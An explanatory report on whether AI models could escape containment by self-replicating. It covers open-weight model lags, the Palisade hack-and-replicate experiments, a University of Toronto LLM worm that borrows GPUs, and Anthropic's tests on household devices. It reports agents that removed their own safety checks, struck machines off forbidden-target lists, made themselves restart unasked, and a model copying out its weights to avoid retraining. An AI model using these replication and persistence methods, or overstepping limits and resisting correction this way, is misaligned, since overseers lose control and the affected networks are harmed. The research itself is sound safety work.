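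Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, allows a rough update with later data. In February 2026, Epoch AI gave 144.9 to Alibaba's hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, which would take up 17.5 GB at 4 bits. The frontier score was 144.6 on March 31, 2025, and 147.1 on April 16, 2025, so the small model was 10 to 11 months behind. But the margin of error on its score runs from 141 to 151. At the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year, the true lag could be about 5 to 14 months.

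The best open-weight models are closer to the frontier but much too big for one card. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured their lag on December 3 by finding the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached each one's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, compared with 368 for the overall leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

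The lag grows each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and several earlier models were about two to six months behind at their release. Raschka also points out that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. This matters for a rogue AI because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face used a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

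These short lags don't apply to gaming cards. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 TB at 4 bits, enough to fill 18 H100s. That is slightly above the draft treaty's reporting line of 16, before counting any working memory. Models that fit on smaller hardware are less capable. In September, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open-weight model was three points behind the leading closed model on the Intelligence Index. The best model that ran on one server was ten points behind, and the best that ran on one GPU was 23 points behind. If that GPU was a data-center chip, the gap for a gaming card would be larger.

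The lag also hasn't shrunk as steadily as some people expected. In mid-2026, the AI company Doubleword extended a trend line in its *Prediction* (2026) and forecast that the gap between open and closed models would vanish around December 3. Raschka published on that day, and the gap on the index he used was three months.

### Equal scores and long tasks

*How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions. One likely reason is that developers can train models on public questions, or on very similar ones. A rogue agent would face problems that nobody had published as a test, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide.

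*Mainframes became personal. So will your data center* (Tunguz, 2026) reports a study in which the best local model matched or beat a frontier model on 71% of ordinary chat and reasoning queries in 2025, up from 23% in 2023. But most such queries need only one answer, while an agent may have to take hundreds of steps without help.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face had used to analyse the July attack. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. AISI also gave it a longer task, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. It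 kept pace with a newer model until step 11 and then stalled.

AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for that particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going. It also treats the result as weaker evidence because AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a similar lag of 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity for the newer GLM-5.3.

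Mozilla found a smaller difference using data from METR, which measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half of the time. Mozilla calculates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed models, which can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. If the same trend applied to a small model 10 or 11 months behind, closed models could handle tasks three and a half to four times as long as it could. When the best closed models manage twelve-hour tasks, the small model on one card would manage tasks of about three hours.

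A model that fits on a gaming card may be much worse at programming than a leading model. FrontierCode 2.0 is a benchmark that grades changes to software by whether the project's maintainer would accept them. Qwen3.8 27B scores 15% and Nanbeige4.3-33B 11%, according to Artificial Analysis, while Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The two sets of results may not be perfectly comparable, but the gap is large.

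Models with the same overall score can also differ widely in the abilities that matter most to a rogue agent. Qwen3.8 27B and Nanbeige4.3-33B tie on the Intelligence Index, but in a test of command-line tasks, Nanbeige completes 30% and Qwen only 6%. Direct tests are a better way to find out whether a model could keep itself running on stolen hardware, and researchers have begun to run them for self-replication.

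### Rising memory prices

A memory shortage has made graphics cards much more expensive. In March 2026, the buying guide CraftRigs found some high-end cards selling for 40–75% above list price. By August, a typical RTX 5090 was listed at about $4,700, more than double Nvidia's official price of $1,999, according to Keenable's *The RTX 5090 is 2026’s fastest gaming card*. CraftRigs and Keenable are not very rigorous sources, but a year earlier Epoch AI had put the RTX 5090's price below $2,500.

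High prices probably slow the spread of capable models only a little. Fewer people will buy large cards, and some will settle for one with 16 GB, which can hold the 13.5 GB model with little room left for text. But many people already have large cards at home, and a rogue AI that took over somebody's computer wouldn't have to pay for it.

Better models also offset higher card prices. The price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025), but that figure is for using models rather than buying memory, and it includes the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. DeepSeek's distilled models are a more direct example, because the size needed to score just over 60% on GPQA-Diamond fell from 32 billion parameters to 8 billion between January and May 2025. If memory needs often fell that fast, doubling card prices would delay the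 spread by only a few months. But one benchmark is weak evidence for that, and a developer can't shrink a model indefinitely.

### Is the lag a countdown or a head start?

In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cybersecurity ability it had ever recorded, in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If that ability takes 10 or 11 months to reach gaming cards, it would fit on one card by about March 2027, and governments could no longer contain it by cutting off data centers.

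But the lag is an average of past results and may not hold for a particular ability. Someone has to train a small model that has the ability and then publish the weights. An ability that depends on a lot of knowledge may not fit into 30 billion parameters. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the April jumps. In October, GLM-5.3 matched the frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier, around or slightly before the time of those jumps, so it may not have caught up with them even on large servers.

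On a more hopeful view, the lag gives defenders a head start. By the time an ability reaches gaming cards, the companies and governments trying to stop a rogue AI will have models almost a year more advanced. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses first. The AI newsletter Interconnects similarly argues that open models are permanently catching up because the best closed ones keep improving.

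However, a head start helps only if people use it. Researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 some security fixes that developers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. The model produced working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. An attacker could therefore have exploited the weaknesses before users received the fixes.

If a model can keep itself running on one card and copy itself to other machines, it will still be able to do so when data centers hold much better models. Those better models might help defenders find it, but Bollinger and colleagues note that an agent running entirely on local hardware leaves fewer traces for outsiders to find. They are more useful for limiting the harm it does, because that depends on how well its targets can protect themselves.

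Cutting off data centers would also take away much of the defenders' lead. Their best models run in the same buildings as everybody else's, so a general shutdown would leave them with only the models they could run on their own machines. To keep their lead, they would have to leave some data centers running and be sure that the rogue AI wasn't in them.

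## Two experiments in which models copied themselves between GPU servers

An AI that runs on one machine is easy to stop if it can't copy itself to another. In the agent escapes of 2026, the weights apparently stayed on the developers' servers, so those incidents don't show whether a model could copy itself. In May and June, two groups of researchers published laboratory tests of this ability, using open-weight models that run on one or two GPUs.

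### The Palisade experiment

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) comes from Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems. The researchers gave an agent control of one machine and told it to break into a second and install a working copy of a model there. Earlier experiments had left out the break-in. In 2025, for example, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model copied itself in 70% of attempts, but it started with access to the target machine.

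A full copy consisted of the weights, the software that runs them, and the harness that turns the model into an agent. The agent received a single prompt and then worked without human help. In most runs, the two machines were isolated containers on one GPU server, which look like separate computers from the inside. The target hosted a simple website in which the researchers had planted one security weakness. Air and colleagues counted a run as a success if the new copy answered a request, whether or not it could then attack anything itself.

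Four of the models were open-weight Qwen models, which copied their own weights. The other six were hosted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, these can't access their own weights, so they installed Qwen's instead. They used Qwen3.5-122B, which has 122 billion parameters and takes up about 119 GB.

| Attacking model | Hardware | Working copies, excluding refusals | Rate if refusals count as failures |
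|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Two H100s | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | One A100 | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | One A100 | 0 of 25 (0%) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Hosted | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Hosted | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Hosted | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Hosted | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
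| GPT-5.1 | Hosted | 0 of 85 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5 | Hosted | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0% |

The A100 is the H100's predecessor, and the version in this experiment also has 80 GB of memory. Some models often refused the task, such as Qwen3.5-122B, which refused in 77 of its 124 runs. The rates that exclude refusals better show what a model could do if it tried. Refusals offer little protection with an open-weight model, because its users can train it not to refuse.

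The model with 27 billion parameters did better than the one with 122 billion, but the difference could be chance. There were few runs, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (about 22–47% for the smaller model and 10–33% for the larger one). The two models also used different harnesses, which may have contributed to the difference.

The hosted models rarely failed to break in. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies. GPT-5 took control in 45 of 47 runs but never got a copy started. Opus 4.6, released nine months after Opus 4, improved mainly at the steps after the break-in, such as moving very large files, installing software and fixing whatever went wrong. Developers want their models to be good at this kind of work because customers pay for it, so it is hard to see how they could hold back this part of self-replication without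 making their models less useful.

In the experiment that produced the 81% figure, Opus 4.6 installed Qwen, a weaker model, rather than itself, so the copies had only Qwen's abilities. If Anthropic had stopped serving Opus 4.6 halfway through a real attack of this kind, Opus would have made no more copies, but the existing Qwen copies would have kept running. A provider could have stopped the agents of 2026 by refusing service, but that would only partly contain an attack like this one.

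### A chain across four machines

Self-replication is a much bigger problem for containment if the copies can make further copies. Air and colleagues first tested this by saving the state of a machine after a successful run and using the new copy as the next attacker. Copies of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 10 of 114 runs against a second target and in 6 of 94 against a third, again excluding refusals. With one attempt at each step, the whole sequence would work only about once in 900 tries, but a real agent could try again after a failure.

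Air and colleagues then ran a chain without saved states, on four ordinary virtual machines from three cloud companies. Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave it one prompt at the start, with no attack code and no information about the later targets. At each step, the current copy broke into the next machine through a different weakness, installed the model, and passed on the prompt. The three steps took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The researchers then ended the experiment while the copy in India was still running and able to continue.

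This shows that such a chain is possible, but not that it is reliable. Air and colleagues describe one successful chain and give no success rate for such chains. If each step succeeded a third of the time, as in the model's earlier runs, a three-step chain would succeed about once in 27 tries.

The speed matters because defenders usually take much longer to detect an intrusion. Air and colleagues put a single replication at 30 to 60 minutes and cite the security company Mandiant's median detection time of 10 days. If every copy made one attempt an hour and a third of the attempts succeeded, one copy would become about a thousand within a day. Palisade has published a simulator for this kind of extrapolation.

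But those thousand copies would need a thousand servers that have suitable GPUs and that the model could find and break into. Air and colleagues think finding them is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test whether the agent could do it, because they gave it the address of its target at every step, including in the four-machine chain. They also concede that only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have suitable GPUs.

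### A worm that borrows GPUs

Most computers have no GPU that could hold a capable model, so in the second experiment, machines with GPUs ran the model for machines without them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2, 2026) presented a prototype built at the University of Toronto and several other institutions. A worm is malicious software that spreads by copying itself from one machine to the next. Traditional worms rely on weaknesses that their makers chose in advance, so fixing those weaknesses stops them. WannaCry, which disrupted organisations in 150 countries in 2017, exploited a single weakness. The Toronto worm uses a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine it finds.

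Guan and colleagues used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one 80 GB A100 GPU. They withheld the model's name, their code and much of the design to avoid helping criminals.

The worm installs the model and a copy of the agent program on machines with a suitable GPU. On other machines, such as office computers or network cameras, it installs only the agent program, which runs commands locally but relies on the model on a GPU machine to choose each next step. If that GPU machine is overloaded or becomes unreachable, the program switches to another. The copies also share the passwords they find and avoid attacking the same target twice.

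Large developers separate the inference server from the scaffold in the same way, but here all of the machines are stolen. The number of infected machines can therefore far exceed the number of GPUs, but each machine without a GPU depends completely on a machine with one.

The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, five of which represented machines with GPUs. The network included Linux and Windows computers and simulated devices such as a printer and a camera. According to a summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the worm found an average of 31.3 vulnerabilities per run, gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. Some runs produced copies seven generations removed from the original.

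Most individual attempts failed. In 954 attempts, the worm identified the target's weakness 785 times, gained administrator access 346 times and got a new copy running 306 times, a success rate of 32%. (Clark, in *Import AI 467*, gives about 37%, mostly because he starts from averages that weight every machine equally.) The worm still reached most of the network because different copies kept retrying the difficult machines.

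It was slow, however, taking about five days to reach half of the network because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. The 20.4 new copies in a week amount to one every eight hours across all the agents. The number of infected machines grew roughly linearly at first and then levelled off, whereas the extrapolation from Palisade's results showed runaway growth.

### Where the worm's model actually ran

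A shortcut in the experiment may partly explain the steady growth. Guan and colleagues had 30 GPUs and wanted to run all 15 trials at the same time, so they didn't put real GPUs in the five machines that were supposed to have them. All the reasoning ran on the 30 GPUs, which were shared and outside the test network. Infecting a "GPU machine" therefore gave the worm another agent but no additional computing power.

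The agents reached this pool through the machine on which the worm had started. Each copy passed its requests to the copy that had created it, and so on back to the first machine. In the main trials, disconnecting that one machine would therefore have cut off every agent from the model. As the paper states, the worm's design has no single point that defenders could take offline, but the 15 trials didn't test this.

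Guan and colleagues tested the missing step separately, with real GPUs in the five machines. They gave the agent administrator passwords, so it only had to install software. In 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%), it set up a working model on the new machine and started an agent that used it. In 30 of the 32, it at least started an agent that relied on the shared pool.

Combining the two tests gives a rough estimate of how the full design might have performed. In the main trials, the worm took over an average of 3.7 of the five GPU machines, even though a configuration error made one of them impossible to break into in ten of the trials. If 68.8% of those takeovers had produced a working model, the worm would have ended the week with about 2.6 model servers of its own. Each A100 could handle roughly three requests at once, and each of the newer cards in the pool about six, so these servers could have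 handled between 8 and 15 simultaneous requests. The shared pool provided capacity for about 10 per trial, which is within that range.

The worm had that capacity from the start, though, because Guan and colleagues assume that it already controls some GPU machines elsewhere from an earlier stage of its spread. They acknowledge that the trials may have gone faster than if the attacker had begun with a single GPU.

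### What cutting off the GPUs would stop

Once transferred, each of Palisade's copies had everything it needed to run. Shutting down the machine in Canada or any company's AI service would not have affected the copies in Finland and India. One A100 or two H100s is also far below the draft treaty's reporting threshold, so even a perfect register would not have listed any of these machines.

However, every copy in both experiments needed a GPU with a lot of memory to run. If responders could cut off every such GPU, both kinds of AI would stop spreading, although cutting the power would have a different effect from cutting only the network links.

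| What responders cut | Copies on GPU machines | Agents on machines without GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Power to every suitable GPU | Stop, but remain on disk | Can no longer decide what to do |
| Network links of every site with a suitable GPU | Keep running, and may spread inside the site | Can no longer decide what to do, unless they are inside such a site |
| Power or links at some of the sites | Continue at the other sites | Switch to a surviving GPU and slow down |

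Cutting off the GPUs would affect the Toronto worm's lower tier most. The programs on 28 of the 33 machines would remain but have no plan to follow, much like the program on Hugging Face's servers that could only check for new commands. They would not be harmless, since the stolen passwords and access to each machine would still be there. If a model server came back online, or somebody brought in a new one, the worm could resume where it left off.

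Turning the power back on before someone had cleaned the machines would be risky. In two of the Toronto runs, agents set their programs to restart automatically if anyone stopped them, though nobody had asked them to. A copy of the model on a server's disk could restart the same way when the power returned.

An incomplete shutdown would have much less effect. One surviving A100 could answer about three requests at a time, compared with about ten in each Toronto trial. If computing power limited the worm's speed, it would spread about a third as fast. Defenders would have more time, but they would still have to find the last GPU.

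Whether they could cut off every suitable GPU depends on where those GPUs are. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-center GPUs over four years, most of them with at least 80 GB of memory. Nearly all of these are presumably in data centers, though not necessarily large ones. But the model also fits on the RTX PRO 6000, a 96 GB card for workstations, which are powerful desktop computers for engineers and designers. An emergency plan that covered only data centers would miss the cards in those computers. Twenty of the 30 GPUs in the Toronto pool were RTX PRO 6000s.

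Air and colleagues say Qwen3.6-27B runs on consumer hardware because it is small enough for an RTX 5090, a gaming card. But they tested it on an A100, which has two and a half times as much memory. The model would need quantization to fit on the RTX 5090, and that might make it less reliable on a long task like this one. It might still be able to copy itself from there, but this experiment doesn't show that. Anthropic's test of models on television boxes and other household devices is more direct evidence about ordinary hardware.

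Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant interviewed in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos can't feasibly replicate itself at present because it needs too much hardware. This fits the earlier calculation that a 10 TB model would have to take over about twenty linked AI servers for every copy. Air and colleagues agree that the hardware requirement is an additional barrier for a rogue frontier model, but they expect it to weaken as small models improve. A frontier model might also install a smaller model instead of copying itself, as Opus 4.6 did in their experiment.

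### Planted weaknesses and missing defenders

Both teams made their targets easy to break into. Each of Palisade's websites had a single, simple weakness and stored the login details for the whole machine, which real websites rarely do. Every machine in the Toronto network had at least one known weakness. Neither team installed the security software a company would normally have, and nobody was trying to stop the agents.

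The Toronto network was also flat, meaning every machine could contact every other. Guan and colleagues call this a worst case and expect that even basic segmentation, which divides a network into parts with restricted connections between them, would substantially limit the worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also says that segmentation, disconnecting infected machines, cancelling stolen passwords and fixing known weaknesses would still interrupt its spread. These measures are also a form of isolation, on the scale of a single company, and they work even if nobody knows where the model is running.

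The copies might also be easy to notice. The experts who spoke to Live Science thought that moving more than 100 GB through a monitored company network would attract attention. Air and colleagues reply that people who work with AI move files of this size all the time. That is probably true at AI companies and university laboratories, where many of the suitable GPUs are, but a hospital or law firm would have more reason to investigate if it suddenly received such a file. The Toronto worm's makers say that it left obvious traces because they chose not to hide it, and that a criminal would try to hide it.

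Both teams accept that their targets were artificial but deny that this undermines their main conclusions. Air and colleagues regard the copying as their contribution and note that other researchers are already finding that open-weight models can break into harder targets. Air's team also used general-purpose harnesses and did no special training, so a specialized harness or additional training could raise the success rates. Guan and colleagues argue that the limitations they found apply to their prototype and not to this type of threat, because a better model would make fewer mistakes.

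These replies are reasonable. The models in both experiments are already out of date, and current ones would probably do better on the same tests. But a higher success rate against planted weaknesses would not show how many real GPU servers are open to attack, which determines whether a self-replicating model would spread to thousands of machines or run out of targets after three.

The experiments also don't show that a model would try to spread unprompted, because the researchers told the agents to do it. Air and colleagues report that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests. They also cite a 2024 study in which Claude 3 Opus, after training on documents about a plan to retrain it to comply with harmful requests, copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials. In the near term, an agent is probably more likely to spread because a person deliberately released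 it. It would be just as hard to contain, because that person might have no way to call it back.

Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto project, said in the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* that researchers needed to understand the threat before criminals worked it out. In his team's experiments, some agents edited their own code to remove a safety check, or took a machine off a list of forbidden targets so they could attack it. No agent got out of the laboratory, because the barriers that mattered were in the host computers running the virtual machines, where the agents couldn't reach them. An off switch inside an infected machine would therefore be much less dependable than one outside it.

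One Toronto run came closest to testing a clean-up, though by accident. The researchers had mistakenly packaged the network's administrator passwords with the worm, which found them and spread very quickly. After 80 hours, the researchers tried to stop all the agents by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and spread through the network again. The passwords gave the worm an unusual advantage, and the team left this run out of its results. But the researchers had advantages too, since they had built the network, had only 33 machines to check, and were dealing with agents that weren't designed to hide.

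## Anthropic's test of models on television boxes and other household devices

Cutting off every GPU with a lot of memory would have stopped the spread in both of those experiments. It would no longer be enough if a model could run and copy itself on cheap household devices connected to the internet. A year earlier, this seemed unlikely to happen soon. In October 2025, the newsletter Import AI (2025) described prototype malware that relied on a language model already installed on the computer it attacked. Most computers had no such model and no chip powerful enough to run one. The malware's maker thought the technique was limited for now to high-end workstations and some new PCs with AI chips.

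Two researchers at Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026), ran the most direct tests of whether an AI needs a data center to replicate. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, they suggest that small models may be months away from being able to self-replicate on devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. They expect that stopping such an AI would be difficult, since responders couldn't end it by unplugging any one machine. Their evidence comes from three tests, which used different models on different hardware.

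### Three separate tests

In the first test, a small model had to get another model working on unfamiliar hardware. The makers of ordinary malware must prepare in advance for each of the many types of household device, but an AI might work out an unfamiliar one by itself. Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, succeeded on eight of the nine types of hardware. According to Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), Qwen installed Llama 3.1 8B, an older open-weight model of about the same size.

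The second test involved running a model but no copying. The researchers split a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes, which connect a television to the internet. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that each box costs about $55 and has 4 GB of memory. No single box could hold the model, so each ran a small piece of it, and together they produced 0.39 tokens per second.

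Only the third test covered the whole replication cycle. Behind a firewall, the researchers set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, and they started an AI worm on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and get a model working on each. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete the cycle, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could be from about 38% to 96%. Some stronger models also completed the cycle, according to a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026).

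| Test | Who set up the model | Model that ran on the devices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar hardware | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Worked on 8 of 9 types |
| Television boxes | The researchers | Gemma 4 26B | 0.39 tokens per second |
| Eight-machine network | GLM-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | All eight machines in 4 of 5 trials |

### No model did everything

GLM-5.2 did not copy itself onto the eight imitation devices, which were much too small for it. It has 744 billion parameters, according to AINews' *GLM-5.2*, so at 4 bits per parameter its weights take up 372 GB, enough to fill the memory of 93 of the television boxes. It ran on a separate server and gave instructions from there, as The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains. The model it installed had about a hundredth as many parameters.

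Unplugging that server would have stopped the spread. The copies of Llama would have kept running, but nothing in the results suggests that they could have continued the replication themselves. The Toronto worm's main trials had a similar weakness, since all of its agents relied on GPUs outside the test network. But the Toronto worm could install its own model on a machine with a suitable GPU, while GLM-5.2 was too large for the kind of device it was infecting.

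The devices were also trivial to access, because the researchers let anyone on the network use them without a login. Zhou and Freeman say this makes their result an upper bound on real-world success. Some household devices are this badly protected, but the test can't show how many.

Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. The earlier experiment by Palisade Research set an easier task. Its 27-billion-parameter model, which copied itself to another machine in 33% of attempts, had a powerful GPU at both ends and only one machine to reach at a time. The worm in Anthropic's network had seven machines to reach. If it had one try at each, it would need to succeed about 97% of the time per machine to reach all seven in four trials out of five. A model that succeeded 84% of the time would reach all seven in only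 about 30% of trials. A real worm could try again after a failure and wouldn't need to reach every machine, so the smaller models may be closer to spreading than this test suggests.

A small model might also get help from a stronger one. Red Code reports no measurable improvement when Qwen3.5-9B had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as an adviser. Perhaps Qwen mostly failed at carrying out steps it could already identify, or made poor use of the advice. Either way, cutting off the hosted adviser would not have slowed Qwen down on this task.

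### What 0.39 tokens per second allows

At 0.39 tokens per second, the fifteen boxes running around the clock can generate about 33,700 tokens a day, or 25,000 words. That is about eighteen words a minute, slower than most people type.

Agents need a lot of tokens. *GLM-5.2*, a review of the model of the same name, puts the model's output at roughly 43,000 tokens per task, which would take the boxes 31 hours to generate. Small models often need more. Qwen3.8 27B, for example, uses about 110,000 tokens per task on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. The table shows how long a task of that length would take on three kinds of hardware. The gaming card's figures are for a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits and are upper limits.

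| Hardware | Tokens per second | Tokens per day | Time for 110,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 television boxes | 0.39 | 33,700 | 3.3 days |
| Server from 2013 without a GPU | 5.2 | 449,000 | 5.9 hours |
| RTX 4090 gaming card | 75 | 6.5 million | 24 minutes |

The figure for the old server comes from *Running Gemma 4 26B at 5 tokens/sec on a 13-year-old Xeon* (Findley, 2026), which describes running the same Gemma model on a machine that cost less than $300. Fifteen television boxes cost about $825 and are thirteen times slower. Television boxes are therefore close to the worst hardware for this model, and an AI with access to ordinary old computers could run considerably faster.

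An agent must also read the results of its commands, which the table leaves out. Findley's server reads text about three times as fast as it writes. At the same ratio, the television boxes would read about 1.2 tokens per second and need more than two hours to read a 10,000-token web page. In the forum thread *GLM-5.2 – How to Run Locally*, one user warned that reading and writing speeds must be compared separately. Another, who works with Claude for only part of the day, reported using more than 5 million tokens a day. Even if the boxes only had to read those tokens, they would need about seven weeks to process one day's work.

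In principle, about thirty gaming cards could write as many tokens per second with Gemma as a million television boxes. The boxes could run about 67,000 copies of the model, which together would write 26,000 tokens per second. A single RTX 5090 could write up to 900, because this version of Gemma uses only about 4 billion of its parameters for each token, or 2 GB at 4 bits.

A large population of slow agents would be best at work that divides into many independent attempts, where most can fail and delay is acceptable. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 17,600 recorded actions. If each had taken 500 tokens of reasoning and typing, one group of fifteen boxes would have needed almost nine months to generate all the tokens, while 700 groups could have done it in nine hours. But many steps in an attack depend on what earlier steps found, and extra groups can't speed those up. OpenAI's agents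 were also far more capable than Gemma.

### A doubling time of days

Zhou and Freeman expect this kind of replicator to have a doubling time of days. The doubling time depends mostly on how long one copy takes to set up the next. Red Code gives Anthropic's estimates of this setup time as 28–51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71–150 hours for Gemma. If every copy sets up another in that time and never fails, the number of copies doubles every one to two days with Qwen, or every three to six days with Gemma.

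Failures make it slower. If a share *p* of the attempts succeeds, the number of copies grows by a factor of 1 + *p* in each set-up period, which gives:

doubling time = set-up time × log 2 ÷ log(1 + p)

Qwen succeeded at the set-up task about 45% of the time at first. When copies left notes for later copies, the rate rose to as much as 84%. Given Qwen's set-up times, an increase from 45% to 84% would shorten the doubling time by almost 40%, from 52–95 hours to 32–58 hours.

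Gemma's estimated doubling time of 71–150 hours may be too short. At 0.39 tokens per second, that is enough time for about 100,000 to 210,000 tokens, which suggests that the estimate covers one long set-up task. But a new copy of Gemma needs fifteen boxes. If each took that long to set up, the next copy would not start running for six weeks to three months. The agent could reuse what had worked on the first box for others of the same type, so the doubling time is probably between these two estimates.

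A population that doubled every three days would grow from one copy to about ten in ten days, a thousand in a month and a million in two months, as long as it didn't run out of devices. This would give defenders much more time than the extrapolation from Palisade's experiment, in which one copy became a thousand within a day. If people cleaned each device within about four days of its infection, on average, the population would shrink. A company with a security team could probably do that on its own network, but it would be much harder with television boxes in people's homes, because the owners have little reason to check them.

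### Will small models catch up by the end of 2026?

The forecast has two steps. Zhou and Freeman calculated that, if small open-weight models kept improving at the same rate, one with 30 billion parameters or fewer would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They called this a rough estimate. They suggested that small replicators might become possible soon afterwards. Red Code's version, in which small models could replicate reliably on commercial devices by the end of the year, merges the two steps and is more alarming than the original.

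A rough check using other data gives a similar date. Hugging Face was already using GLM-5.2 in July 2026, and AISI found it four to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. It was therefore about level with the best closed models of December 2025 to March 2026. According to Epoch AI's scores, a small model that fits on a gaming card was 10 to 11 months behind the frontier. Adding that lag suggests that such a model would match GLM-5.2 between October 2026 and February 2027.

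But the small models available in early December don't seem to have reached that level at computer work. Artificial Analysis tested two of the best, and they completed 30% and 6% of a set of command-line tasks. AINews reports that GLM-5.2 scored above 80% on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of the same kind. The two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty, so the exact gap doesn't mean much, but it is large. Setting up software through a command line is most of what a replicator has to do.

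Somewhat larger models are catching up faster. Smol AI (2026) reported in August that GLM-5.3-Flash, with 320 billion parameters, scored within three points of the much more expensive GLM-5.3 on the Intelligence Index. GLM-5.3-Flash is less than half the size of GLM-5.2, but more than ten times the limit in the forecast. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights would fill the memory of 40 television boxes.

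The forecast therefore looks a little early, though a single good release could change that before the end of the year. Repeating the eight-machine test with the newest small models would provide the best evidence. Even if they succeeded, the hardware problem would remain, because a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 GB at 4 bits and would still have to be spread over several television boxes.

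### The critics

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, made the most detailed objections. He pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the prompts told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. He considered the experiment "engineered to succeed" and said it still didn't demonstrate what the headline suggested. He saw no self-replication, hacking or agency in it. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of the technology news site The Register made similar objections, according to the Dispute Index.

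Kurtzer is right about the headline. A reader who sees that AI models "may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter" could easily conclude that a model has done so, but the only open-weight model to complete the cycle depended on a separate server. Zhou and Freeman do describe that server and the missing logins, and the claim in their opening paragraph is a forecast. But Nolan's summary, that small models can handle many of the steps but can't yet complete the whole process, is clearer than the headline.

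His other objections are weaker. An experiment on whether a model can spread has to tell it to spread, and somebody could release such a worm on purpose with the same instructions. Leaving out the login made the test easier, but it let the researchers study the later steps separately. Those steps deserve their own test because most of the hosted models' failures in Palisade's experiment came after the break-in. Kurtzer is right that Zhou and Freeman can't claim to have shown hacking, since they didn't test it.

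Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the findings, because it sells access to hosted models, which compete with the open-weight models it presents as the danger. An independent group should therefore repeat the tests, although the reported results are so modest that they are hard to see as advertising. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, viewed the work more favourably and called it a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

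### Surviving and doing harm

Premise 4 of the containment argument is that whatever survives outside the data centers is too weak or too slow to matter. An AI can survive if it replaces its copies as fast as it loses them, even if it works slowly and most of its attempts fail. To do serious harm, it would usually have to outwit people trying to stop it, who could react within minutes while each of its decisions took hours. Zhou and Freeman's results suggest that small models are approaching the ability to survive on weak hardware, but contain no evidence that a model could do serious harm from there.

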